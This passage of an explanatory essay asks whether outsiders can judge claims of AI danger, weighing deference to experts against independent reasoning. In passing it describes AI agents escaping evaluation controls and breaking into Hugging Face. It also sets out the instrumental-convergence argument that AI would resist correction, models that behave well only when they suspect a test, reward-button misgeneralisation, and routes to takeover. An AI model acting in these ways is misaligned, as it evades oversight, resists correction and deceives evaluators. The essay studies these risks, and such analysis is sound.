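# Judging AI danger without machine-learning expertise, and what physical and computational limits add

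## The question, and what a claim of AI danger contains

A danger claim is a claim that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Many people who now have to take a view on such claims, including legislators and voters, are outsiders, meaning that they have no training in machine learning, the field that produces today's AI systems, and do not work in it. The specialists who do work in it disagree about these claims, so outsiders have no single expert view to adopt.

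Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for work on the neural networks behind current AI. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade seemed not unreasonable, but added that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026). Bengio has compared the present course to Russian roulette. LeCun is not worried about extinction "at all" (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). In 2024 he put the chance below 0.01%, less than a thousandth of Hinton's figure.

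Such numbers differ partly because people are answering different questions. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, has said there is a 0% chance that AI will destroy the world by 2030. Hinton's reply, in NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*, was a 10 to 20% risk of catastrophic harm, which Hinton called more of a gut feeling than a scientific estimate. They could both be right, because Hinton's estimate has no date and includes disasters short of the end of the world.

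People who agree about the facts can still disagree about the danger. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) got around their controls during an evaluation at OpenAI, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hinton sees this as a stark warning of what agents can already do. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did what people had asked of them, inside leaky and badly designed enclosures, and that such incidents are "totally preventable". The two disagree about what the break-in implies for more capable systems, and more detail about the break-in would probably not resolve that.

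Several AI bills are circulating in the US Congress without a consensus on their core ideas, and in a September poll 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The most sweeping proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence, roughly an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. "It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down,'" Sanders said in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). His remark implies that a person without technical training can understand enough to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Bengio chairs, describes policymakers as facing an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early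 can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

The first question is whether outsiders can judge claims of AI danger reasonably, and how. The second is whether physical and computational limits offer them a shortcut. A physicist who knows nothing about machine learning can still work out how much energy a computation must use. If limits of that sort showed that dangerous AI was impossible, or centuries away, outsiders could settle the matter without the specialists. Whether the limits show either depends on what a claim of danger contains, and explaining that requires defining some terms.

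### How developers train an AI system, and how they measure the training

Programmers write ordinary software line by line and can read it afterwards. Developers of current AI systems write a comparatively short program that runs the training, and the training produces the rest. The system is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (its parameters) that together turn an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. At the start, the parameters are random and the guesses are worthless. The training program compares each guess with the word that actually came next, calculates how to change each parameter to make the guess slightly better, adjusts them all a little, and repeats this over trillions of words. Developers then train the network further on examples of good answers and on tasks that give a numerical reward for success.

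AI Impacts, a research group that collects arguments and evidence about the future of AI, concludes in its account of "powerful black boxes" that developers do not understand the mechanisms their systems end up using. No line of the program specifies the system's goals, so a developer who wants to know them has to test the system's behaviour or try to decipher its parameters, which is still difficult.

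The usual measure of a training run is the amount of arithmetic in it. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication, and "compute" is the field's word for computing power. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each fragment of text, a fragment being a short word or part of a longer one. For a network with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments of text, the total is

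6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP.

A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about what a leading AI chip achieved in practice in 2023, would take about 800 years to do this computation, and ten thousand such chips would take a month.

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The House version of the Sanders and Casar bill uses the same number in its definition of an advanced AI system, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, which would put them about one order of magnitude,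 a factor of ten, above the legal threshold. Disputes about the limits of AI often depend on how many orders of magnitude separate a limit from present practice. A ceiling two orders above (a factor of 100) could matter within years, while one fifteen orders above might never matter.

Counting raw operations misses part of the progress, because developers also find better methods. Suppose a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the arithmetic. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP with the new method is then equivalent to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the old one. Effective compute is the product of computing power and this algorithmic gain. As algorithms improve, a developer can stay under a fixed legal threshold and still build a more capable system every year, which is presumably one reason the House bill provides for an annual adjustment. A limit on hardware also doesn't establish a limit on effective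 compute unless someone has shown that the algorithms cannot improve much further.

### One danger argument, taken apart

AI Impacts lists ten arguments that AI threatens humanity's existence. They overlap, but a flaw in one does not necessarily refute the others, or claims of AI danger in general. One argument is that AI could speed up the invention of weapons, which could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its users wanted. Another appeals to expert opinion.

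One of the most common arguments that AI is dangerous is the argument from "competent non-aligned agents". Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The argument is that people will build AI systems that pursue goals by themselves, will fail to give them goals compatible with human welfare, and will make them competent enough to achieve the goals they end up with. It is a good example to examine because these claims are so different from one another.

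The longer version, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), rests on two assumptions. The first is that humanity at some point develops superhuman AI, meaning systems at least as good as any human at more or less every task and far better at some. The second is that nobody takes further special action against the danger. This second assumption describes the default so that people can decide whether to act, and is not a prediction that they will do nothing.

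The claim of danger depends on three further premises. The first is that at least some superhuman systems will be goal-directed, meaning they systematically choose actions that make some outcomes more likely than others. Such systems are useful, so people will buy them. Training may also produce them unintentionally, and there are theoretical reasons to think that a slightly goal-directed system will become more so.

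The second premise is that the outcomes these systems prefer will probably be as bad as extinction. Nobody has a description of human goals that a machine could use, and training may instil goals other than the ones the trainers intended. AI Impacts gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to raise one company's revenue. It might serve the company well for a time, but do increasing damage as it gained power to pursue that goal.

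The claim that AI is dangerous relies heavily on instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals give an agent the same sub-goals. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, explain it through self-preservation, since an AI that ceases to exist cannot accomplish any objective. The same reasoning applies to acquiring resources, improving its own thinking and keeping its goals unchanged. A system with slightly wrong goals would therefore have a motive to resist people who tried to correct those goals.

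The third premise is that systems with bad goals would achieve those goals, or at least take control of the future from humans. This could happen quickly if a system already has, or gains through rapid self-improvement, enough intelligence to destroy humanity in a short time. It could also happen slowly, with AI systems gradually gaining power and resources because they are better than people at acquiring them.

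The table sorts these parts by the kind of knowledge that bears on each. The argument is AI Impacts'; the sorting is not.

| Part of the argument | Kind | What would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| People develop superhuman AI | Machine learning; physics or computing | Trends in what systems can do; how much compute the world can supply |
| Nobody takes further special action | Institutions and people | Laws, company practice, treaties |
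| Companies build goal-directed systems because they are useful | Institutions and people | What customers buy and firms deploy |
| Training produces goal-directedness that nobody intended | Machine learning | Experiments on trained systems |
| Slightly goal-directed systems become more so | Conceptual | Whether inconsistent preferences really cost an agent anything |
| Different goals lead to the same sub-goals | Conceptual | Whether the reasoning holds for modest or limited goals |
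| Developers cannot reliably instil the goals they choose | Machine learning | Tests of alignment methods |
| Competition does not favour the safer systems | Institutions and people | Costs of safety, market pressure, regulation |
| Fast route: a system far above human ability defeats humanity | Physics or computing; machine learning | Room for improvement above human level; speed of self-improvement |
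| Slow route: AI systems gradually gather power | Institutions and people | Who may own property, hold office or command weapons |

The sorting is rough. Instrumental convergence, for instance, is an argument about agents of any kind, but whether a particular trained system behaves that way has to be tested by experiment. Even so, no profession covers the whole table. Machine learning is the whole subject of only two rows and part of the subject of two more. Four rows concern institutions and people, where an economist or a lawyer may know more than someone who trains neural networks.

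The form of the argument also helps explain why intelligent people disagree so widely. The conclusion requires several things to be true, so their probabilities multiply, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. In an argument with five steps, someone who gives each step 80% arrives at 0.8⁵, or about 33%, while someone who gives each 32% arrives at about 0.3%. Their estimates differ by a factor of 2.5 on each step and nearly a hundred on the conclusion. Real disagreements are less regular, but two people can still reach very different conclusions without either making a large mistake at any step.

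AI Impacts calls the argument suggestive but not watertight, and an outsider can follow several of its objections without knowing any machine learning. Horses are useful and have goals of a sort, but they do not pursue any single end with zeal, and useful AI may be similar. Corporations are also more competent than any individual and pursue their own aims, so anyone who accepts the argument needs to explain why corporations have not ended humanity. Finally, an advanced AI should be compared with humans who have the best available technology, including other AI, and its advantage over them may be much smaller than its advantage over unaided humans. These objections do not refute the argument outright, but they bear on how goal-directed AI will be, how far its goals will diverge from human ones and how large its advantage will be, all of which are matters of degree.

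### Physical limits, theorem limits and bottlenecks

Another objection on the same page is that some skills have little headroom, or room for improvement above human performance. Machines cannot beat a competent human at tic-tac-toe, and they could not design a fork twice as good as existing ones, because most of a fork's value comes from having prongs on a handle. If the skills that matter in a struggle for power are like that, greater intelligence gives little advantage. AI Impacts considers it an open question how much headroom those skills have. Arguments from limits bear on this question, and the word "limit" covers three different things.

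A physical limit is a bound set by a law of nature, whatever the technology. For example, no signal travels faster than light. In a computer that runs at three billion cycles a second, light covers ten centimetres per cycle, so a signal needs at least ten cycles to cross a machine one metre wide. The Landauer limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit of information at a given temperature, is another physical limit.

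A theorem limit is a mathematically proved bound that holds under stated assumptions. In tic-tac-toe, for example, checking every possible game proves that a player who makes no mistakes never loses, so no opponent, however intelligent, can beat such a player. This assumes that both sides keep to the rules. The theorem doesn't cover a machine that distracts its opponent or alters the board. Much of the dispute about such limits is over whether the real situation meets the assumptions.

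A bottleneck is a shortage of something such as chips, power, data or money. Time and spending can ease a bottleneck, but they cannot change a physical limit such as the speed of light. For example, a company that wants to train a system ten times larger may find that the local grid will not be able to supply enough electricity for several years. The company can wait, buy its own generators or build elsewhere.

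Each kind of limit affects a different part of the table. A physical limit or a theorem would refute the assumption that people will develop superhuman AI only if it ruled out systems that are as good as any human at nearly everything and substantially better at some things. Intelligence cannot grow forever, but the argument does not require it to. A somewhat higher limit might still block the fast route by capping how far a machine could pull ahead. The slow route would remain open, because it requires only that AI systems be better than people, on average, at gaining power and resources. A bottleneck mostly causes delay, which matters to the assumption that nobody takes further action because it gives people more time to act.

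## The case for leaving the judgement to machine-learning specialists

The argument that AI is dangerous depends on several questions about machine learning, such as whether training gives AI systems goals that nobody intended. One view is that outsiders should defer to specialists on these questions, that is, adopt beliefs because the specialists hold them, without checking the reasons. There is a serious philosophical case that deferring is often rational.

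### Why deferring can be rational

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could perhaps collect the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but he has far too many to do it for all of them. He argues that a person can have good reasons to believe something by having good reasons to believe that someone else does. A patient who knows nothing about the heart can still know that her cardiologist trained for years and that other doctors recommend him. Her reasons concern the cardiologist and not the heart, so someone she relies on, directly or indirectly, must have examined the medical evidence.

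Hardwig thinks this works even for a layperson who has not studied the question, could not learn how to, cannot assess the expert's evidence and may not understand it. A person can also understand evidence without being able to assess it. Hardwig can follow a study of how mass media affect voters, for example, but is not competent to judge its methods. A reader from global health was in much the same position with *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a critique of a leading advocate of the danger claim. The reader understood most of it, but that is not enough to tell whether the critique is right if its weak point is an assumption that only people who train models would think to question.

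Hardwig argues that if beliefs held on authority were irrational, people would become less rational as their culture learned more, which he considers absurd. He concludes that laypeople cannot rationally refuse to defer to someone they accept as an expert. A layperson might think of a devastating objection, but only someone with the expert's training can tell that it is devastating. A patient whose doctors disagree should not make her own diagnosis, even after reading up on her condition.

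There is an exception for experts who are biased, dishonest, protecting colleagues or giving in to pressure from their field. Hardwig notes that bias matters more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments directly. The exception is large in AI because many leading specialists work for companies that sell AI systems.

A bigger difficulty is that the specialists disagree. Hardwig grants that a layperson then has no method for deciding, and must suspend belief or, if that is impossible, choose a belief for reasons that Hardwig admits are not rational. Ranking the experts sometimes helps, but Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are hard to rank because they shared a prize for related work. A legislator who suspends belief still has to act, since rejecting a bill is also a decision. Hardwig's argument therefore helps outsiders most with narrower questions on which specialists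 agree, such as whether a developer can look up a trained system's goals in its code.

Experts also depend on one another. Hardwig describes a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, collecting the data took perhaps another 50, and one group then spent about 60 more analysing a third of the data. Many of the 99 could not have explained how a particular number in the paper was derived, and none was competent to revise the theory that the experiment tested. Hardwig suggests that perhaps only the community, and no single person, knows such a result. A machine-learning specialist who judges the whole claim that AI is dangerous is likewise a layperson on much of it.

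### Competence in the wrong field

Many of the outsiders who speak most confidently about AI are experts in something else. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) examines people who are competent in one field but pass judgement in another where they are not. The chemist Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes in chemistry and peace, and later maintained that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When medical researchers tested these claims and did not find the benefits, Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science.

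Ballantyne defines expertise as having enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to evaluate it. Trespassers lack at least one of these and often do not notice. One reason is the Dunning-Kruger effect, the psychological finding that people who know little about a subject also tend to lack the knowledge that would reveal their ignorance. Another, for successful scientists, is that they are used to being right.

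Experiments on how well skills carry over from one task to another give Ballantyne more direct evidence. In one, researchers slipped a trick question into a set of ordinary mathematics problems: a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, so how old is the captain? About three quarters of the pupils gave a number. One who answered 36 explained that adding was the kind of thing you do in problems like this. In another experiment, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare that had the same structure.

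Skills do sometimes carry over. Boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster than other boys when experimenters moved an underwater target to a new depth. But the task had hardly changed, and Ballantyne concludes that a skill is less likely to help the more a new situation differs from the one where it was learned. Most of these experiments tested schoolchildren or used puzzles, so they are only weak evidence about physicists who write on AI. Stories like Pauling's don't establish how often trespassers go wrong either. Ballantyne also mentions the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who apologised in 1944 for writing a book about biology. The book later inspired some of the scientists who worked out DNA's structure.

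Ballantyne thinks a trespasser can have a good excuse but seldom does. One possible excuse is that evidence from the trespasser's own field settles the question. A physicist who claimed that the laws of nature rule out dangerous AI would be offering this excuse, and if the claim held, the physicist would not need to know any machine learning. Ballantyne tests such claims by asking why informed people are still arguing if the evidence is conclusive. A physicist could more modestly make only conditional claims, such as that if a dangerous AI needs a certain number of operations, it will use at least a certain amount of energy, and leave others to estimate the number of operations.

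Ballantyne's argument also applies to the specialists. He is most concerned with "hybridized" questions, which need evidence or skills from more than one field, and the danger of AI is one of these. A machine-learning researcher who announces a probability of human extinction is trespassing on several other fields. Ballantyne would advise that researcher to learn those fields, work with people who know them, or keep to narrower questions. So his argument supports leaving the machine-learning parts of the question to machine-learning specialists, but not the conclusion. It also doesn't cover people with no special expertise, such as most voters.

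Other writers think he draws the boundaries too strictly. *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, asks who gets to decide where a field of expertise ends. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers have a good defence more often than most philosophers recognise. But they still require a trespasser to know how and to whom to defer, by which they mean taking very seriously both the opinions in a field and the shape of its debates. An outsider who met that condition would already have read a good deal about machine learning.

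### How much background people have asked for

In April 2014, some participants on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI danger, tried to say how much background a person needs to judge that danger. They were commenting on Armstrong's *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), which warns that if people ask an AI to design future worlds for their approval, it may find worlds that win approval but are otherwise terrible.

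One sceptic, whom another commenter addressed as Alexander, said he was neither a programmer nor a computer scientist. He had been reading Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder and the best-known advocate of the claim that AI is dangerous, and took him to mean that the academic consensus was unreliable and that training in AI was worse than useless. He therefore asked what the prerequisites were for grasping the truth about AI risks.

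The answer was a grasp of programming and computer science, at a minimum. Alexander said that he could write a simple web crawler, a program that collects web pages automatically, and asked whether that counted. A programmer replied with a rough scale based on the largest project a person has designed and written:

| Size of project | What it tests |
|---|---|
| 100 lines | The mechanics of programming |
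| 1,000 lines | Dividing a problem into parts |
| 10,000 lines | Choosing the right concepts |
| 50,000 lines | Adding, splitting and discarding concepts across a large system |

Others warned that a bad programmer can easily turn a 10,000-line project into 50,000 lines. The mathematical requirements were lower. Alexander thought he needed several more years of study before he could take a machine-learning course. But someone who had done well in such courses told him he would probably be fine if he could update a probability on new evidence and invert a matrix, both standard undergraduate exercises.

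The argument for programming was that it trains habits of thought. A programmer who confuses two concepts, or uses one without thinking it through, soon finds that the program does not work. One participant considered this training necessary, though probably not sufficient, and said that nothing else could provide it. Another called that a "high priesthood" claim and asked which mental skills had been so rare before programming became widespread, only about 30 years earlier. Plenty of other activities also expose mistakes quickly.

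A third participant proposed a compromise. In this view, the useful habit is knowing intuitively that there is no magic in what you are building, and that when it fails, your own instructions or assumptions are at fault. Other engineers and research physicists have this habit too, and programming is just the quickest and cheapest way to acquire it. But many programmers do not apply it outside their work. I think this is the most plausible position in the thread, but it weakens the case for deferring to programmers in particular.

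Alexander had a different objection. If he was wrong because he lacked training, he expected people to refute him with technical arguments he could not follow. Instead he got informal arguments and what he regarded as half-baked science fiction. People with technical training also disagreed with each other. A trained computer scientist said he had checked the claims of Yudkowsky's institute and found them basically correct, and that a working but subhuman general AI already existed and would become superhuman with enough computing power. Another participant who knew the subject compared this to writing a program that tries out every possible brain and then calling the resurrection of the dead an engineering problem. Alexander could hardly have judged which of them was right. Researchers have since run experiments on how well non-experts judge specialist questions.

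### What ignorance of training gets wrong

The case for specialists is more convincing when a particular fact about machine learning changes the answer. For example, when an AI's goals come from training, developers don't write those goals into its code. They choose which behaviour to reward, and training strengthens whatever in the network led to the reward. Many people respond to the danger claim by saying that developers should just not program an AI to want power. That would be sensible advice for ordinary software, but it doesn't apply to goals that developers never programmed.

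A commenter in the *Siren worlds* thread explained why the result can differ from what the developers meant. Suppose a person presses a button whenever the system does something good, so that the person's approval and the button press always occur together in training. A system that learned to care about the button would score as well as one that learned to care about what the person wanted, and the difference might appear only once the system could press the button itself. Rewarding a system for not seeking power has the same weakness, because the system might learn to avoid seeking power only when somebody would notice. This doesn't prove that training will produce a dangerous goal, but it means that developers cannot prevent one just by not putting it in.

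Alexander had made a more careful version of the same objection. He argued that an intelligently designed program will either work as intended or fail chaotically, and that a program for adding 1 and 1 will not take over the world by mistake. He made an exception for AI produced by an evolutionary process or by imitating the brain, which he agreed might be both capable and unfriendly. Current training is closer to his exception, because nobody sets the parameters by hand. Being able to program does not stop people from assuming that AI is designed by hand. Another commenter remarked that writing goals directly into the code appeals most to people who can code but have never worked on AI.

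Safety tests can mislead outsiders in a less obvious way. In one 2026 test, a new model behaved badly far less often than an earlier one, but it also often suspected that it was being tested. An outsider who saw only the first result would conclude that the new model was much safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old model never suspects a test and behaves badly 40% of the time. The new model has exactly the same tendencies, but it recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those. Its measured rate is

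(1 − 0.9) × 40% = 4%.

The measured rate of bad behaviour has fallen by a factor of ten, although the model would behave no better when it did not suspect a test. *AI risk*, an older summary on LessWrong, warned that a dangerous AI would have a motive to seem safe in training, so an outsider can learn that this might happen. But it takes a specialist to estimate how much of a measured improvement it explains, because a model may suspect a test and still behave as it would have anyway. Specialists can compare the tests that aroused suspicion with those that did not, make the tests more like ordinary work, or suppress the internal activity that goes with suspicion and see whether behaviour gets worse.

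Other technical details make no difference to the danger. One participant in the 2014 thread called Armstrong's problem overfitting, which happens when a system learns the accidental features of its examples as well as the real pattern. Someone replied that this was the wrong term, because the system in Armstrong's story has learned a real pattern, what people approve of, but that pattern is the wrong target. Although the correction doesn't affect Armstrong's warning, it would matter to someone choosing a remedy, because more examples often cure overfitting but would not correct a wrong target.

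### The dispute over Yudkowsky's competence

Critics have turned the demand for technical knowledge against Yudkowsky. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call him the central figure of the AI safety community and regard *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, as the closest thing to a standard statement of its case. They have a stake in the dispute, because they are defending their own work against people who say it will destroy the world.

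Critics who question Yudkowsky's competence say that he formed his views in the 2000s, before deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) took over the field. They say he has no training or research experience in it, relies on loose analogies and gets basic concepts wrong. They consider this fatal to his argument because he thinks extinction is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods. In their view, such confidence requires a detailed account of how deep learning produces dangerous systems, and they doubt he understands it well enough to give one. Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI and the brain, separately criticizes his physics.

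Yudkowsky's defenders reply that outsiders can find someone with credentials to say almost anything, so those who defer should look at the balance of expert opinion. Plenty of respected specialists, including some who disagree with him on much else, think he knows enough to be worth listening to. The defenders also cite Hinton, who shares his concern about extinction. The critics answer, fairly, that Hinton has endorsed the concern and not Yudkowsky's grasp of deep learning. But if Yudkowsky is wrong about deep learning, outsiders have less reason to accept that extinction is nearly certain, while Hinton's much lower estimate of the risk has to be judged on other grounds.

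Some people who worry about AI doubt that specialists deserve this much deference. They say that from about 2005 to 2015 most machine-learning experts dismissed the danger because superintelligence seemed so far away, and that people outside the field took it seriously first. An outsider who deferred throughout would have changed their mind only when the specialists did, and so would have had less time to prepare.

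## The case that careful outsiders can judge

The opposing view is that careful outsiders can judge the danger claim for themselves, because its central premises are not about machine learning. Instrumental convergence, for example, was as true or false in 1950 as it is now. A commenter on LessWrong argued that a student could spend six years on a doctorate in machine learning without hearing about the dangers of advanced AI. The student might learn how to design an operating system, but that does not help to judge whether an AI would resist being switched off.

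Even if that is right, outsiders may not judge well, because a question that lies outside machine learning can still be too hard for most people. *AI Safety* (2024) agrees that the arguments for existential risk are basically logical or philosophical, and that data could settle few of the questions. But its writer had done almost no thinking about the philosophy, and so gives weight to the consensus among apparent experts, including philosophers of AI.

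### Hard calls and easy calls

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they think this question is manageable by distinguishing hard predictions about the future from easy ones. In a passage that Quirk quotes with approval in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, they point out that nobody can predict the numbers in a lottery draw, but anyone can predict that your ticket will lose. Nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube will end up in a glass of hot water, but anyone can predict that the cube will melt. Almost every path leads to the same result, so a forecaster doesn't need to know which path events will take.

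They think the outcome of superintelligence is easy to predict but its date is hard to predict. Soares told Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment that the critical threshold might be a year away or ten, but that it was much easier to predict that companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars would reach it eventually. The distinction is useful to outsiders because someone who has been wrong about dates may still be right about the outcome, and a reader who finds a flaw in one story of an AI takeover has not refuted the general claim.

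But a prediction isn't easy just because someone calls it easy. Quirk searched the book for the phrase "easy call" and listed a dozen examples. Some are safe, such as the prediction that the chess program Stockfish will beat you. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that one failed. In 1972, anyone would have predicted that the flight attendant Vesna Vulović would die when her plane broke up in the air, but she survived. Quirk accepts that artificial minds will greatly exceed human ones and that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but is less persuaded that it would choose to or that it would fail to serve its makers.

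That doubt concerns the premise that depends most on how training works. In a lottery that draws six numbers from 49, a ticket matches one of 13,983,816 possible draws. The corresponding claim about AI is that nearly all the goals training might produce would be fatal to humans. Nearly all conceivable goals may be fatal, but training does not pick goals at random. It favours systems that do well on tasks people have chosen, and nobody can yet calculate how far that shifts the odds. Yudkowsky and Soares think it shifts them very little. In a passage quoted in *Book Review*, they call an AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely" to match human ones, however people train it. Their claim is largely about machine learning, and they say the outcome is an easy call only "with enough background knowledge and careful reasoning".

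Other reviewers dispute that the judgment is easy. Kraus (2025) objects in the title of his review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* complains that such a claim needs extraordinary evidence but is supported by a "daisy chain of thought experiments."

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a reader who can't tell whether the first counterargument defeats their case can still see that we can't easily predict that everything will be fine. Quirk finds this weaker conclusion quite persuasive, and an outsider can accept it without knowing any machine learning. It may be enough for some decisions. Quirk, for example, would not build superintelligence whether the probability of disaster was 10%, 50% or 90%.

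### An argument older than deep learning

Another reason to trust outsiders is that people made the main arguments long before deep learning existed, so the arguments don't depend on it. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) traces the history of such ideas back to the Industrial Revolution. In 1844 Benjamin Disraeli, later the British prime minister, raised the idea of machines making machines in his novel *Coningsby*. *AI Doomerism in 1879* (Gross, 2025) highlights a chapter by the novelist George Eliot, whose narrator fears that machines may come to supply, repair and reproduce themselves, and then replace people. His optimistic friend Trost answers that "when we cease, they cease," because machines depend on human beings.

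In the discussion of Gross's post, one critic used this history to argue against the danger claim. If a Victorian novelist could give the core of the case, the critic said, then technical arguments are probably not what convinces people today. The critic added that such general reasoning might show that a catastrophe is possible, but many people now say that it is likely. Someone replied that Leonardo da Vinci believed in flying machines without understanding aerodynamics, and that this did not make the Wright brothers' confidence any less technical. Another reply was that Victorians must also have believed that tools always serve their makers, so the age of an idea counts against reassuring views as much as against alarming ones.

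The replies are reasonable, but the critic's distinction between possible and likely matters a great deal to outsiders. One participant who took the danger seriously thought that arguments a Victorian could follow might justify a probability above 5%, but not above 50%. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and a probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. To get from one to the other, a person needs evidence that multiplies the odds by

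19 × 19 = 361.

The evidence must be 361 times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it will not. Outsiders cannot easily check whether evidence from the behaviour of trained systems is that strong. General reasoning may convince them that the danger deserves attention, but it is unlikely to justify near certainty.

Sceptics can rely on general reasoning too. Alexander, the sceptic in the comments on *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, expected technical rebuttals if ignorance was his problem, but got none. That doesn't prove him right, because an informal answer can correct a mistake in an informal argument. But people who say outsiders can see the danger without training cannot consistently dismiss sceptical outsiders for lacking it.

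### The amateurs who followed Covid

The LessWrong commenter who mentioned the doctorate also gave Covid as an example of amateurs doing well. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is neither a doctor nor an epidemiologist, analysed the pandemic every week and, by the commenter's account, kept making points that became common knowledge only weeks or months later. The commenter also said that people on the forum knew masks and ventilation mattered more than hand-washing long before the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency, accepted this.

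The commenter picked these successes after the answers were known, from a forum the commenter used, and did not list the forum's mistakes. If 1,000 amateurs each answered ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about eleven would get at least nine right, and those eleven would look impressive in hindsight. A fair test would collect the forum's disagreements with official bodies before anyone knew the answers, and then score both sides.

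*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* collects apparent failures as evidence that Yudkowsky made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. Its author later said that a second version would either drop the overall claim about how far to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly. A list of failures, like a list of successes, is weak evidence about a forecaster's record unless someone also counts the predictions left off it.

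According to *On AI Doom*, a personal blog post, disease specialists had warned for decades that the world was unprepared for a pandemic. In 2019 the United States had 12 million usable N95 masks against an estimated need of 3.5 billion. If that is right, institutions failed partly because they ignored their own specialists. An amateur who read those specialists carefully could do better than an official body without knowing more than the specialists did.

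Amateurs who followed Covid also received new figures on infections and deaths all the time, so they could find and correct their errors. Nobody gets such feedback on a forecast of human extinction. The Covid case is decent evidence that careful outsiders can sometimes beat official bodies, but it gives little idea of how often they would do so on AI.

### Good arguments for false conclusions

Informal arguments about new technology can be persuasive and wrong. One person with over a decade of experience in AI complains that people who don't build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often a clean-sounding story fails. Barnett and colleagues go further and call the stories of doom unfalsifiable. A commenter objected to the insistence that only empirical evidence should count. The objection is fair, since a valid argument from true premises needs no experiment, but outsiders still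 have to recognise when an argument is valid and its premises are true.

The psychiatrist who blogs as Scott Alexander (not the Alexander of the 2014 thread) described this difficulty in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). A friend in business had complained that he could not find people with the basic skill of accepting a conclusion once they had a valid argument for it. Scott thinks most people are right not to do this. When he read Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric rewriting of ancient history, he found it convincing, then found the rebuttals convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He apparently could not tell a good argument from a bad one in a field he did not know, so the sensible course was to ignore the arguments and keep his original view.

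A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, and then meets an argument for it. If the claim is true, the reader will find the argument convincing 90% of the time, and if it is false, 80% of the time. For a reader who is convinced, the probability should become

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 11%.

In this case, being convinced gives the reader almost no evidence that the claim is true. If false claims convinced the same reader only 10% of the time, the probability that it is true would be 50%. The weight of being convinced depends on how often the reader falls for wrong arguments in that field, and few people know this about themselves.

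One reader of the essay remarked that wrong positions with convincing arguments usually concern distant, abstract things rather than everyday questions. The danger of AI is also distant and abstract. Scott's advice applies to arguments that AI is safe as well as to arguments that it is dangerous, and where specialists disagree there is no settled view to return to. A person who followed the advice would probably stay uncertain rather than conclude that the risk is negligible.

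### Believing reasoning one cannot follow

Some people think they have judged an argument when they have really judged the person making it. *Sea Monsters*, a dialogue on LessWrong, gives an example. Bob belongs to a web forum called MoreRight, an obvious stand-in for LessWrong, whose members think that intelligent sea creatures will end humanity. When his friend Alice asks why he believes this, he admits that he does not really understand the reasoning. He says that everyone relies on others for most of their beliefs, such as those about the moon landing, and that he has read the forum for years and is impressed by its members.

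He then pictures the experts as concentric circles, with MoreRight in the middle, surrounded by researchers on the safety of marine intelligence, then researchers on marine intelligence generally, then other biologists. Concern rises towards the centre, which Bob takes as a sign that people worry more when they look more closely.

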